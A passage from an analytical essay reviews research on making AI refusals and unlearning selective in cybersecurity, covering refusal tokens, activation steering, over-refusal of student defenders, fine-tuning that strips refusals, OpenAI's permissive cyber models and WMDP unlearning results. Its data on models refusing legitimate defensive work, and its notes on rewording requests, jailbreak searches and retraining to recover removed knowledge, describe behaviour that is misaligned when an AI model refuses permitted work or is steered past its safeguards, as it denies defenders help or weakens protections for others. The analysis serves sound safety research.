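Ordinary refusal training gives a model one overall tendency to refuse, which developers can adjust only by retraining. Two research methods let developers control refusal separately for each category of request.

Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned models on answers that each began with a special marker. One marker indicated a normal answer, and each of the others indicated a refusal for a particular kind of reason. The model learned to predict the right marker before writing its answer. A developer can therefore have the model refuse a request when the probability of a refusal marker passes a chosen threshold. A security company might set its model to refuse exploit requests once their marker's probability reaches 20%, but to refuse code review only above 90%. The developer can change these thresholds without further training.

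Those experiments used broad categories, such as unsafe requests and requests that left out necessary information, and had no separate categories for exploit development and patch testing. A developer could add these categories, but would first have to label thousands of requests as one or the other, and the model would learn the mistakes and arbitrary choices in the labels.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025) took a different route in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. They calculated one direction, $c$, that marks a category of request, and another, $v$, that produces refusal. While the model reads a request, the software checks how strongly its hidden state $h$ points along $c$:

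$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h, \text{proj}_c h) > \tau \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and the cosine measures how much of $h$ that part accounts for. If the cosine exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the software adds the refusal direction with strength $\alpha$, and the model refuses. Otherwise the hidden state passed to the next layer, $h'$, equals $h$.

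Of the two methods, only refusal tokens put a category boundary in the weights. Training with refusal tokens changes the weights, whereas conditional steering leaves them unchanged. The thresholds for refusal tokens are still stored outside the weights. Someone who copied only the weights would therefore get a refusal-token model's category predictions, but none of the restrictions of conditional steering.

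Both methods also depend on a reliable way to recognise the category. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) prefer to change the weights, partly for this reason and partly because of evidence that steering directions do not always generalise to new prompts.

### False refusals at a cyber-defence competition

The most detailed data here on models refusing defenders' requests come from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The study covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all from 2024. Every request came from a defender in an authorised contest, so the researchers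 counted every refusal as an error.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a computer's settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
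| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |

The refusal rate for system hardening is surprising, because hardening is among the most purely defensive kinds of security work. The way Campbell and colleagues counted refusals may explain part of it. Their program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any one of a list of typical refusal phrases. The list included "I'm unable to", which is a reasonable sign of refusal, but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about malware will often call a file potentially malicious, and good advice on hardening will often mention what an open port could be used for. The program may therefore have counted useful answers as refusals, perhaps most often in the two categories with the highest refusal rates.

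Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program had marked 50% of them as refusals; by majority vote, the researchers marked 35%. They accept that their published refusal rates are upper bounds. Cutting every rate by 30% would not correct them, because the sample clearly contained far more refusals than the full set and the error may vary between categories.

The ratio of 2.72 for attack vocabulary is probably more reliable, because a counting error could produce it only by affecting one group more than the other. But attack vocabulary explains fewer of the refusals than the ratio suggests. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the 11 words on the list, and that these requests accounted for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals.

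In the paper's analysis, the overall meaning of a request predicted refusal better than attack words and authorisation did, although Campbell's summary for Scale, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data. The researchers trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only attack words and authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a request's overall meaning, scored 0.827. Refused requests also tended to resemble each other. Of their ten nearest neighbours, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% for requests that the models answered.

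This suggests that the models had learned something subtler than a list of forbidden words. They seem to refuse requests that are close in meaning to the harmful examples from training, and many defensive requests are. The obvious remedy is to train on more pairs of answers to such defensive requests, with the helpful answer marked as better. Nobody retrained a model in the study, so its results don't show how well this would work.

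Requests that claimed the work was authorised, with phrases such as "blue team" (the usual name for defenders in an exercise), were refused almost twice as often as requests without them. Students may have mentioned authorisation mostly when asking for something risky, which would produce this pattern even if the phrases had no effect. To test for that, the researchers rewrote refused requests without the phrases, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they don't report resending the refused requests unchanged. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so some of those requests would probably have been answered on a second try anyway.

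The highest refusal rate the researchers reported was 50%, for requests that combined authorisation and attack vocabulary. This is even weaker evidence, because their percentages imply that it is based on about ten requests.

One request the researchers print shows how hard it is to separate attack requests from defence requests. To train competitors, a student asked Llama for a program that would scan every web app on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. Llama refused, but it helped after the researchers reworded the request. The request is dual-use, so nobody could say which response was the mistake without knowing who was asking.

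A model that believed every claim of authorisation would be easy to fool, so some distrust is reasonable. But it makes little sense for defenders to get worse results when they honestly explain a request than when they say nothing about it. Splitting a request into steps can also hide its purpose. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a policy essay from an AI security company, gives the example of a port scanner, which is only a loop plus some code that opens a connection.

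Irregular concludes that any refusal policy will both block some legitimate work and let some attacks through. Whether or not a theorem forces that trade-off, the Scale data can't confirm or refute it. They contain no attackers, so a model that answered everything would have had a perfect score.

Defenders have the same complaint about newer models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had been unable to use frontier models while responding to a break-in. Neither report separates refusals by the model from blocks by a safety classifier.

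### Spillover between categories

If different kinds of refusal rely on the same mechanisms inside the model, a developer who adjusts one kind may affect the others. Mushtaq and colleagues at Amazon tested this by removing refusals from two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

They gave each model 1,400 requests for help with cyberattacks and kept the ones it refused, 620 for Mistral and 700 for Qwen. Then they trained the model to make those refusals less likely, using essentially direct preference optimisation without the better answer. The model's own refusal serves as the rejected answer, $y_l$. In a separate experiment, they did the same with requests about physical safety, such as instructions for explosives. The table shows the percentage of test requests that each model refused in three categories. For bias, the percentage also includes unbiased answers.

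| Model | Cybersecurity | Physical safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 67 | 94 | 96.5 |
| Mistral, cybersecurity refusals removed | 6 | 64 | 94.5 |
| Mistral, physical-safety refusals removed | 10 | 36.6 | 39.5 |
| Qwen, original | 93 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity refusals removed | 10 | 91 | 94.5 |
| Qwen, physical-safety refusals removed | 13 | 18.3 | 62 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals worked well and had fairly limited side effects. Mistral lost 30 points on physical safety, but Qwen lost only seven, and most other categories barely changed. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by 0.3 points or less. Removing physical-safety refusals affected other categories much more, and nearly eliminated cybersecurity refusals in both models.

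Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, a term other researchers had coined for models that began giving malicious answers on many topics after training on insecure code. A lower refusal rate is milder, but it still matters for security because a developer could make a model refuse fewer hacking requests while working on something else.

The pattern matched the overlap they measured inside Mistral. They calculated a direction for each category from 200 requests and compared it with the hidden states for other categories in the model's fifth layer. The cybersecurity direction overlapped mostly with physical safety, while the physical-safety direction overlapped with every category. Two interventions are too few to establish that overlap predicts spillover.

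While removing physical-safety refusals, they also trained the models on correct refusals from the other categories and ordinary harmless requests, to preserve refusals in those categories. Mistral's cybersecurity refusal rate recovered to 69.5%, slightly above its original level. Qwen's recovered to 55%, well below its original 93%. Both models still answered most physical-safety requests.

So training could give these models different refusal policies for hacking and for explosives, at least roughly, if the training data covered both. That is encouraging for selective refusal, but exploit development and patch validation are much closer in meaning than hacking and bomb-making, so the spillover between them would probably be worse. The experiment also removed refusals for all cyberattack requests, without trying to keep some of them.

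### OpenAI's models for vetted defenders

OpenAI has changed which security requests much larger models refuse, and sells these models to security professionals whose identity it has checked. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced the first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April. OpenAI fine-tuned it from GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. It also added skills, including analysing compiled programs without their source code.

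GPT-5.5-Cyber, which followed in May, is a cleaner test because OpenAI said it had trained the model primarily to be more permissive and did not intend to make it much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also offered vetted defenders the ordinary GPT-5.5 with looser safety classifiers, so we can compare a change around the model with a change to its weights. With looser classifiers, GPT-5.5 wrote the React exploit that the standard service had declined to write, but refused when the user asked it to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the attack on a test server.

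By June, OpenAI was again changing permissiveness and capability at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that an update had made GPT-5.5-Cyber both more permissive and more capable. The updated model reproduced 85.6% of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

The clearest numbers on refusal concern GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.6 Sol and released in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often each model complies with advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains, bypassing logins and gaining extra privileges on a machine.

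| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with system-level safeguards removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the separate safeguards barely changed how Sol responded, so for these requests the refusals came from the model itself. Further training then raised the completion rate by 93 percentage points. OpenAI could therefore use training to move a boundary it had trained into the weights.

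Capability changed much less than willingness did. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, ExploitGym. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports. On ExploitBench, a harder test of exploiting the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 steps, and the gap narrowed when the limit was 600. OpenAI's account contradicts Infosecurity Magazine's report that the new model won every test. Sol could evidently do much of this work already and had learned to refuse it.

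This looks like good evidence that weights can hold a refusal policy separately from a skill, but weaker evidence that the policy can be selective. OpenAI says that Sol without its system-level safeguards supports secure code review, malware analysis and patch validation. If so, its weights are roughly selective, since it helps with those tasks while declining 98% of the advanced requests. But OpenAI gives no completion rate for the defensive tasks, so we don't know how often Sol wrongly refuses them. OpenAI also chose the advanced requests itself, hasn't said how many there were, and counted whether the model responded, which is easier than responding correctly.

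OpenAI also reports no figures for what GPT-5.6-Cyber still refuses. The model might decline requests that serve only criminals, or it might now refuse very few security requests. OpenAI does not say whether refusals outside security changed, as they did in Mistral. Readers would need both sets of figures to tell whether fine-tuning changed which requests the model refuses or mostly stopped it from refusing.

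One of OpenAI's sample requests asks for a tool that bypasses password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. Both thieves and hired security testers might want such a tool. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the code. Sol refused the request with and without the extra safeguards, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused. OpenAI trained two models to respond differently to the same request, and it checks users' identities before deciding who may use the permissive one.

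Developers also need to adjust a refusal boundary as the underlying models change. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. The statement covers high-risk requests in general. According to thezvi, the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

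OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November, describes a different kind of restraint. The company trained its newest security model to find and test flaws while staying within limits that a researcher sets, so it will attack a permitted system but should leave others alone. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the model exploited 48.5% of the targets in ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In a separate version of the test with a tempting service outside the permitted scope, it left that service alone in 99.93% of runs, even without extra safety instructions.

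Training can therefore make a model respect a stated limit very reliably, at least when nobody is trying to talk it out of it. Respecting stated limits may be a better target for training than telling attack from defence, because the limits are written in the prompt and the model doesn't have to guess the user's motives. This training protects bystanders from an agent that does more than it was asked to, but it offers much less protection against a user who lists somebody else's network as their own.

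## Can unlearning delete attack knowledge and spare defence knowledge?

Unlearning would remove the attacking skill itself, so that a model couldn't help with an attack even if a user got past its refusals. Researchers have tried this on cybersecurity since 2024, mostly with small open models, and they usually measure success with the same multiple-choice exam. They can make a model do badly on the exam, but it is much less clear whether the model also becomes worse at breaking into computers, or stays as good at defending them.

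### What the WMDP exam tests

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, of which 1,987 cover cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Anybody who read an exam on the most dangerous facts would learn those facts, so the team used questions about neighbouring knowledge as a proxy. They assumed that a model that had lost the neighbouring knowledge would also have lost much of the dangerous kind.

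The cyber questions cover four stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding flaws and preparing exploits, launching the exploits, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. Li and colleagues emphasise the second stage, which they say is often the hardest. Preparing an exploit for a valuable target can take years, but far less skilled people can use it once somebody has packaged it in a tool.

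A typical question might ask what a piece of source code does, how to read a captured network packet, or what a well-known hacking tool is for. The exam includes exploit writing only in very simple forms.

Li and colleagues chose mainly offensive topics, so that a model could forget them and still help defenders. But Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, judged 20 of a sample of 128 cyber questions harmless, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. If the sample is typical, a model that scored no better than chance on the whole exam would have forgotten things that every system administrator needs to know.

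### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also published an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It scrambles the hidden states that a model produces when it processes text on a chosen topic, so that the later layers can't use them.

For cybersecurity, the forget set consists of passages on hacking topics from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set is a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU has one loss for each set:

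$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

- $x_f$ is text from the forget set and $x_r$ is text from the retain set.
- $h_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state that the model being changed produces at one chosen layer, and $h_0(x)$ is the hidden state from a frozen copy of the original model.
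- $u$ is a random direction, picked once at the start, and $c$ sets how far along it the target lies.
- $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts.
- The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow.

The first loss is small when the model's activations on hacking text are close to the random target, and the second is small when its activations on Wikipedia text stay close to what they were before unlearning.

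In a toy example, each hidden state has only two numbers. A hacking passage produces the hidden state (3, 1), the random target is (0, 10), and a Wikipedia passage produces (2, 2). The forget loss is 3² + 9² = 90. The retain loss is 0 because the model and its frozen copy are still identical, so only the forget loss affects the first update.

If the update moves the hacking passage a tenth of the way to the target, to (2.7, 1.9), the forget loss falls to 72.9. But the model processes both passages with the same weights, so the update also moves the Wikipedia passage, perhaps to (1.9, 2.3). Its retain loss is then 0.1, which adds 10 to the total loss if α is 100. The next update has to keep pushing the hacking passage towards the target while pulling the Wikipedia passage back.

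Training can easily change the hidden states for one kind of text and preserve those for another if the two are very different. If they are nearly the same, almost any change to one will also change the other, and training ends in a compromise. A defender's patch notes are closer to hacking text than most Wikipedia articles are, so they are harder to preserve.

### What it removed

The first version of the WMDP paper used a close relative of RMU called CUT. CUT pushed hidden states in the direction that separates the prompt "You are a novice at penetration testing" from the same prompt with "an expert" in place of "a novice", whereas RMU pushes them toward a random target. Li and colleagues compared CUT with three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and also tested it on the larger Yi-34B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the cyber exam and on MMLU,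 a general-knowledge test. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after LLMU | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| Zephyr-7B after SSD | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The three older methods removed less cyber knowledge than CUT and did more damage elsewhere. CUT reduced Zephyr's cyber score to the level of guessing and lowered its general knowledge score by only 1.5 points. RMU gave a similar result when Easley and Farquhar later ran it on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The cyber score fell by 24 points from 58%, and MMLU hardly changed.

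These results look less good once we consider what else the models forgot. Li and colleagues report that CUT preserved college computer science but greatly reduced Zephyr's score in computer security, the MMLU subject closest to the exam. They concede that CUT removed introductory security knowledge and say that RMU also lowers accuracy in computer security. These losses barely affect the overall MMLU score because it covers 57 subjects. If all subjects counted equally, a 40-point fall in one would lower the average by only 0.7 points.

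So these methods could separate security from the rest of computing, but they were much worse at separating attack from defence within security, which Moussouris said could not be done.

One likely cause is the retain set, which was a collection of Wikipedia articles and so did nothing to protect what a defender knows. Li and colleagues had built a second retain set from ordinary cybersecurity text, but they left it out because CUT worked better when the forget and retain sets were clearly different. They explain that similar text makes the model relearn what it is supposed to forget. This fits Moussouris's argument, because the text that would have protected defensive knowledge also helped to bring back offensive knowledge. However, this evidence comes from one blunt method tested on small models from 2024, and the team published the unused set in the hope that somebody would find a way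 to use it.

It is also uncertain how much knowledge the unlearning removed. Li and colleagues trained simple programs, called linear probes, to read the right answers off the altered models' hidden states, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for a jailbreak on one cyber question and one biology question. The search found a jailbreak for the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Both results are encouraging, though the search covered only two questions. In a later version of the paper, they acknowledge that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

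Newer methods have improved on these numbers on the same exam. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower cyber scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on two small models. Its method also uses Wikipedia articles as the retain set, so it doesn't directly protect defensive knowledge either.

### Protecting the directions that defenders use

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) starts from benign requests that closely resemble harmful ones. The method finds the directions in the model's hidden states that these benign requests use, then allows only weight changes that have no effect along those directions.

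A layer multiplies the incoming hidden state $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, so if unlearning changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W h$. Unlearning doesn't affect defensive work at this layer if $\Delta W h = 0$ for every hidden state that the work produces. Ronchetti satisfies this condition in four steps.

1. Run the benign requests through the model, record the hidden state at every word fragment, and average the products $hh^{T}$ into one matrix, $K$.
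2. Find the eigenvectors of $K$. These are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the benign hidden states' squared length lies along each.
3. Keep the first $r$ directions, enough to account for a chosen share of the total (95% in the main tests), and make them the columns of a matrix $V$.
4. Form $P = I - VV^{T}$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, and apply $\Delta W P$ instead of $\Delta W$.

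Multiplying by $P$ deletes whatever part of a hidden state lies along the kept directions. To see why, take any benign hidden state made up entirely of those directions. It can be written as $Va$ for some list of numbers $a$. Because the columns of $V$ have length 1 and stand at right angles, $V^{T}V = I$, and therefore

$$P(Va) = Va - V(V^{T}V)a = Va - Va = 0.$$

The change in output is then $\Delta W P V a = 0$, however large $\Delta W$ is.

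For an example in two dimensions, suppose the benign requests all point along (0.6, 0.8). Then

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose also that the layer has a single output and that unlearning would change its weights by (5, 0). Multiplying this change by $P$ gives (3.2, −2.4). The table shows how much the output changes for four hidden states.

| Hidden state | Change without $P$ | Change with $P$ |
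|---|---|---|
| Benign request from the sample, (3, 4) | 15 | 0 |
| Attack request, (4, 3) | 20 | 5.6 |
| Attack request that points the same way as the sample, (6, 8) | 30 | 0 |
| Benign request unlike the sample, (4, 3.5) | 20 | 4.4 |

The projection leaves the layer's output for the sampled request unchanged, as promised, and still changes its output for the first attack request. But it can't change the output for an attack request that lies wholly along the benign direction. That request represents the dual-use case, because the projection protects whatever attack and defence share at that layer.

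The last row shows that the guarantee does not cover benign requests that point in a direction absent from the sample. For example, if the sample contained many requests to repair code but none to write a file that triggers the flaw, the method might damage the model's ability to test patches without affecting its ability to write them.

Ronchetti's measurements suggest that such gaps are likely. The protected directions took up on average 4.0% of the available dimensions with 10 benign requests, 16.0% with 100, and 26.6% with 500. Ronchetti sees the slowing growth as encouraging because it leaves room for unlearning. But the growth also means that the smaller samples missed many directions, and that 500 requests probably missed some too.

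The threshold covers 95% of the squared length of the benign hidden states, averaged over every word fragment, including common words such as "the". It doesn't measure how much of a defender's ability is protected, so a direction that is very important for patching but rarely comes up could fall in the unprotected 5%.

### What happened in the tests

Ronchetti tried two ways of choosing $\Delta W$ on four small open models. The first, projected LoRA, trains a small add-on to the weights to predict hacking text badly. The second, weight surgery, calculates the main directions of hacking text and subtracts them in one step. Both apply the projection and alter only the last quarter of the layers. The table gives percentages of correct answers with the 95% threshold.

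| Model | WMDP-Cyber, original | After LoRA | After surgery | MMLU, original | After LoRA | After surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 | 40.6 | 39.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 | 28.1 | 31.5 | 52.4 | 32.3 | 41.1 |

Three of the models lost almost no knowledge. Granite lost a lot, but not selectively. LoRA removed 77% of its cyber knowledge and 73% of its general knowledge, measured as the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing. Raising the threshold to 99% brought the MMLU score back up to 43.3%, but also raised the cyber score to 33.3%.

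Ronchetti nevertheless claims "strong dual-use concept separation" in the paper's abstract, based on testing the models with ConceptGuard, a dataset that pairs each harmful request with a benign one from the same field. LoRA reduced Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, and Qwen still complied with every benign request.

This is selective refusal, not selective capability. Ronchetti largely says this, writing that the method mainly steers a model towards refusing and doesn't erase the underlying facts. The proposed explanation is that training makes technical answers to harmful requests less likely, so the model falls back on refusals it had already learned. Results from SmolLM3 support this, since it complied with nearly every harmful request before unlearning and, with no learned refusals to fall back on, kept complying afterwards.

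A further test with Qwen supports the same conclusion. When Ronchetti put one harmless question and answer before each harmful request, the altered model's compliance rose from 1.5% to 15.8%. The harmless example probably weakened the model's refusal, since it could hardly have restored deleted knowledge.

The score for benign requests also counts whether the model complied, not whether it answered correctly, so a high score doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge. Granite complied with 99.8% of benign requests after losing most of its general knowledge. The paper also doesn't show how much the projection helped, because it gives no MMLU score for the control model that Ronchetti trained without the projection.

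This is a recent single-author preprint that uses models with three or four billion weights and doesn't compare its method directly with RMU. The mathematics is sound, and choosing matched benign requests is a clear improvement on using Wikipedia. But the experiments don't yet show a model that has lost offensive knowledge and kept closely related defensive knowledge.

### Making an attack question look ordinary

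Easley and Farquhar got better results with a method called LIRA, which changes how the model interprets an instruction. They argue that ordinary safety training often barely changes the model's internal representation of a harmful request and diverts it into a refusal at the last moment. LIRA is designed to make the model represent the harmful request as if it were harmless.

For unlearning, this means training the model against a classifier. The researchers first train the classifier on the model's hidden states to recognise questions about hacking. They then freeze the classifier and adjust the model's middle layers until it can no longer recognise those questions. A second loss keeps the model's answers to ordinary computing questions close to the original answers. The researchers then retrain the classifier on the altered hidden states and repeat the process.

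The data needed cleaning first. Many documents in the WMDP collection were text copied from GitHub pages, with at most a few useful sentences among the menu labels. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turned the usable documents into questions and answers.

The table gives the change in each score. Cross-entropy rises as the probability the model gives to the correct written answer falls, so successful unlearning should raise it sharply on hacking questions but not on ordinary computing questions. Gradient difference is a simple baseline that trains the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set.

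| Model | Method | WMDP-Cyber, points | Cross-entropy, hacking | Cross-entropy, computing | MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
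| Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

On the exam, RMU did slightly better than LIRA with Gemma and slightly worse with Llama. The two methods differed more on written answers. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, LIRA made each word fragment of a correct hacking answer about 220 times less likely on average for Gemma, while RMU made it about five times less likely. After RMU, answers also often contained strings of nonsense.

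LIRA lowered Gemma's score on the cyber exam from 58% to 37%. Easley and Farquhar think that is about right, because they found harmless questions in the exam, and a model that answered all of those correctly and guessed at the rest would score roughly 37%. If the model were only 58% accurate on the harmless questions, the ideal score would be 30%. But they stopped training when accuracy dropped below 38%, so the result partly reflects that choice. You also can't tell from the overall score whether the model's remaining correct answers were to the harmless questions.

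This is the best evidence here that unlearning can be precise, and it counts somewhat against Moussouris's view. A model lost most of its knowledge of one part of computing with no measurable loss in general computing knowledge. But the researchers don't report scores for reviewing code, repairing flaws or responding to a break-in, where damage would be expected given RMU's record with computer security.

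The method could have trouble with those tasks because it depends on the classifier telling the two kinds of question apart. Easley and Farquhar expect it to do best where a coherent property separates them. Such a property separates hacking from file compression, but may not separate a request to trigger a flaw in order to exploit it from a request to trigger the same flaw in order to check a patch.

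They say there is no guarantee that the knowledge has left the model, and that it may only have become impossible to express. An attacker who can retrain the weights might get it back.

### Facts and skills

If a method deleted every fact in the WMDP exam and nothing else, the model would be ignorant of hacking in roughly the same way as a bright programmer who has never studied security. How much that would protect anyone depends on what exploit development involves.

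A model that had forgotten every hacking tool could still read the code of the earlier program that copies a name into a 64-byte block, find the missing length check, and make the program crash. To turn the crash into control of the machine, the model would need to know how programs arrange their memory. People who write compilers and debuggers need to know that too, so a developer could hardly delete that knowledge.

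A model can't deduce other facts by reasoning about code, such as the names of commands in Metasploit, a popular collection of ready-made exploits. But an attacker can supply them by pasting the manual into the prompt or giving the model a web browser. Established exploitation techniques can be worked out, but specialists took years to develop them. A model that had unlearned them would have to get them from its prompt or reinvent them, which would slow down a weak model a great deal and a strong one less.

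Li and colleagues drew part of this distinction. They say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, whereas a model with a high score may still be harmless because it can't reason well enough to combine what it knows. The second claim seems right, but it weakens the first. If reasoning is separate from knowledge, deleting facts leaves the reasoning in place, and an attacker can supply facts more easily than reasoning.

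"The WMDP Benchmark" tests whether unlearning reaches beyond the published exam questions. RMU lowered Zephyr's score on 122 biology questions, withheld as too sensitive to publish, about as much as on the published ones. This is useful evidence, but it only shows that forgetting spreads from some facts to others. The paper describes no withheld set for cybersecurity, and the altered models weren't asked to attack anything.

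The wider field has the same gap. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey research up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, and mostly describe the targets of unlearning as "harmful factual associations". They distinguish three depths of unlearning. A method may stop a model from expressing what it knows, weaken the knowledge in its hidden states, or make the model equivalent to one that never trained on the forget set. They call the last of these true forgetting, and conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves it. They also say that WMDP and similar benchmarks are good at detecting suppressed answers but can't prove that the knowledge is gone.

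Shankar and colleagues also hold that nothing short of true forgetting counts as a meaningful defence against dangerous knowledge. That seems too strict for a closed model, whose users can only send it prompts. Weaker unlearning would be worth having if it made them spend weeks on something that now takes an hour.

Even true forgetting may not make a model safe. It requires only that the altered model match one that never saw the forget set. If Zhuo and colleagues are right that attacking skill comes largely from general reasoning, a model could meet that standard and still write exploits. Only experiments with training data can settle whether models trained without attack material keep the skill.

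However, the argument can be taken too far, because it assumes that a model can rebuild what it has lost, and none of these papers tests whether models do. Human experts rely heavily on remembered techniques, and models probably benefit from them too.

### What the unlearning researchers reply

People who work on unlearning know most of these objections, and they often claim less in the body of a paper than in its abstract. Easley and Farquhar regard a lower exam score as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model has lost the knowledge. A model that answers "A" every time may still have it, so they also measured written answers. They insist on testing the benign knowledge closest to the forget set, because damaging the whole model can bring a score down to chance. They doubt that developers would use a method that made a model worse at computing in general.

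Li and colleagues argue instead that a lack of facts can stop an attacker even if skill matters more. A cyberweapon needs several components, such as a way in and a payload, and an attacker who is missing one can't proceed. This argument is more convincing for beginners than for experts. A beginner may not know which tool to use or what to ask for, and a model that has unlearned this information can't provide it. An expert already knows it and wants help with the difficult part, which depends on reasoning.

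Two years before the Fable 5 episode, they conceded that because cybersecurity knowledge is so often dual-use, unlearning it "may harm defenders as much as attackers". They proposed that developers serve the altered model to the general public and keep the original for approved users, such as security professionals. They did not claim that a better algorithm would soon prevent the harm. Their plan doesn't prevent the damage Moussouris warned of either, but it is meant to spare defenders who can prove who they are.

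One could test her claim directly by giving the same model BountyBench's Exploit and Patch tasks before and after unlearning. The forget set would contain worked examples of exploit development, and the retain set would contain repairs of the same flaws with the tests that check them. None of the experiments above did this, and their models would have been poorly suited to it because a model with three or nine billion weights probably completes so few of these tasks that it has little exploit skill to remove or patching skill to preserve.

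## Can attack knowledge be kept out, or confined to removable weights, during training?

Unlearning undoes what a model has learned. A developer who controls the training can act earlier, by removing the unwanted text beforehand or by confining what the model learns from it to weights that can be deleted later. Researchers have had good results with both approaches in biology but have hardly tried either in cybersecurity, where the unwanted text is much harder to tell from the rest.

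### Filtering biology out of the training text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on an ordinary collection of text and the others on the same collection without most of its material on dual-use biology.

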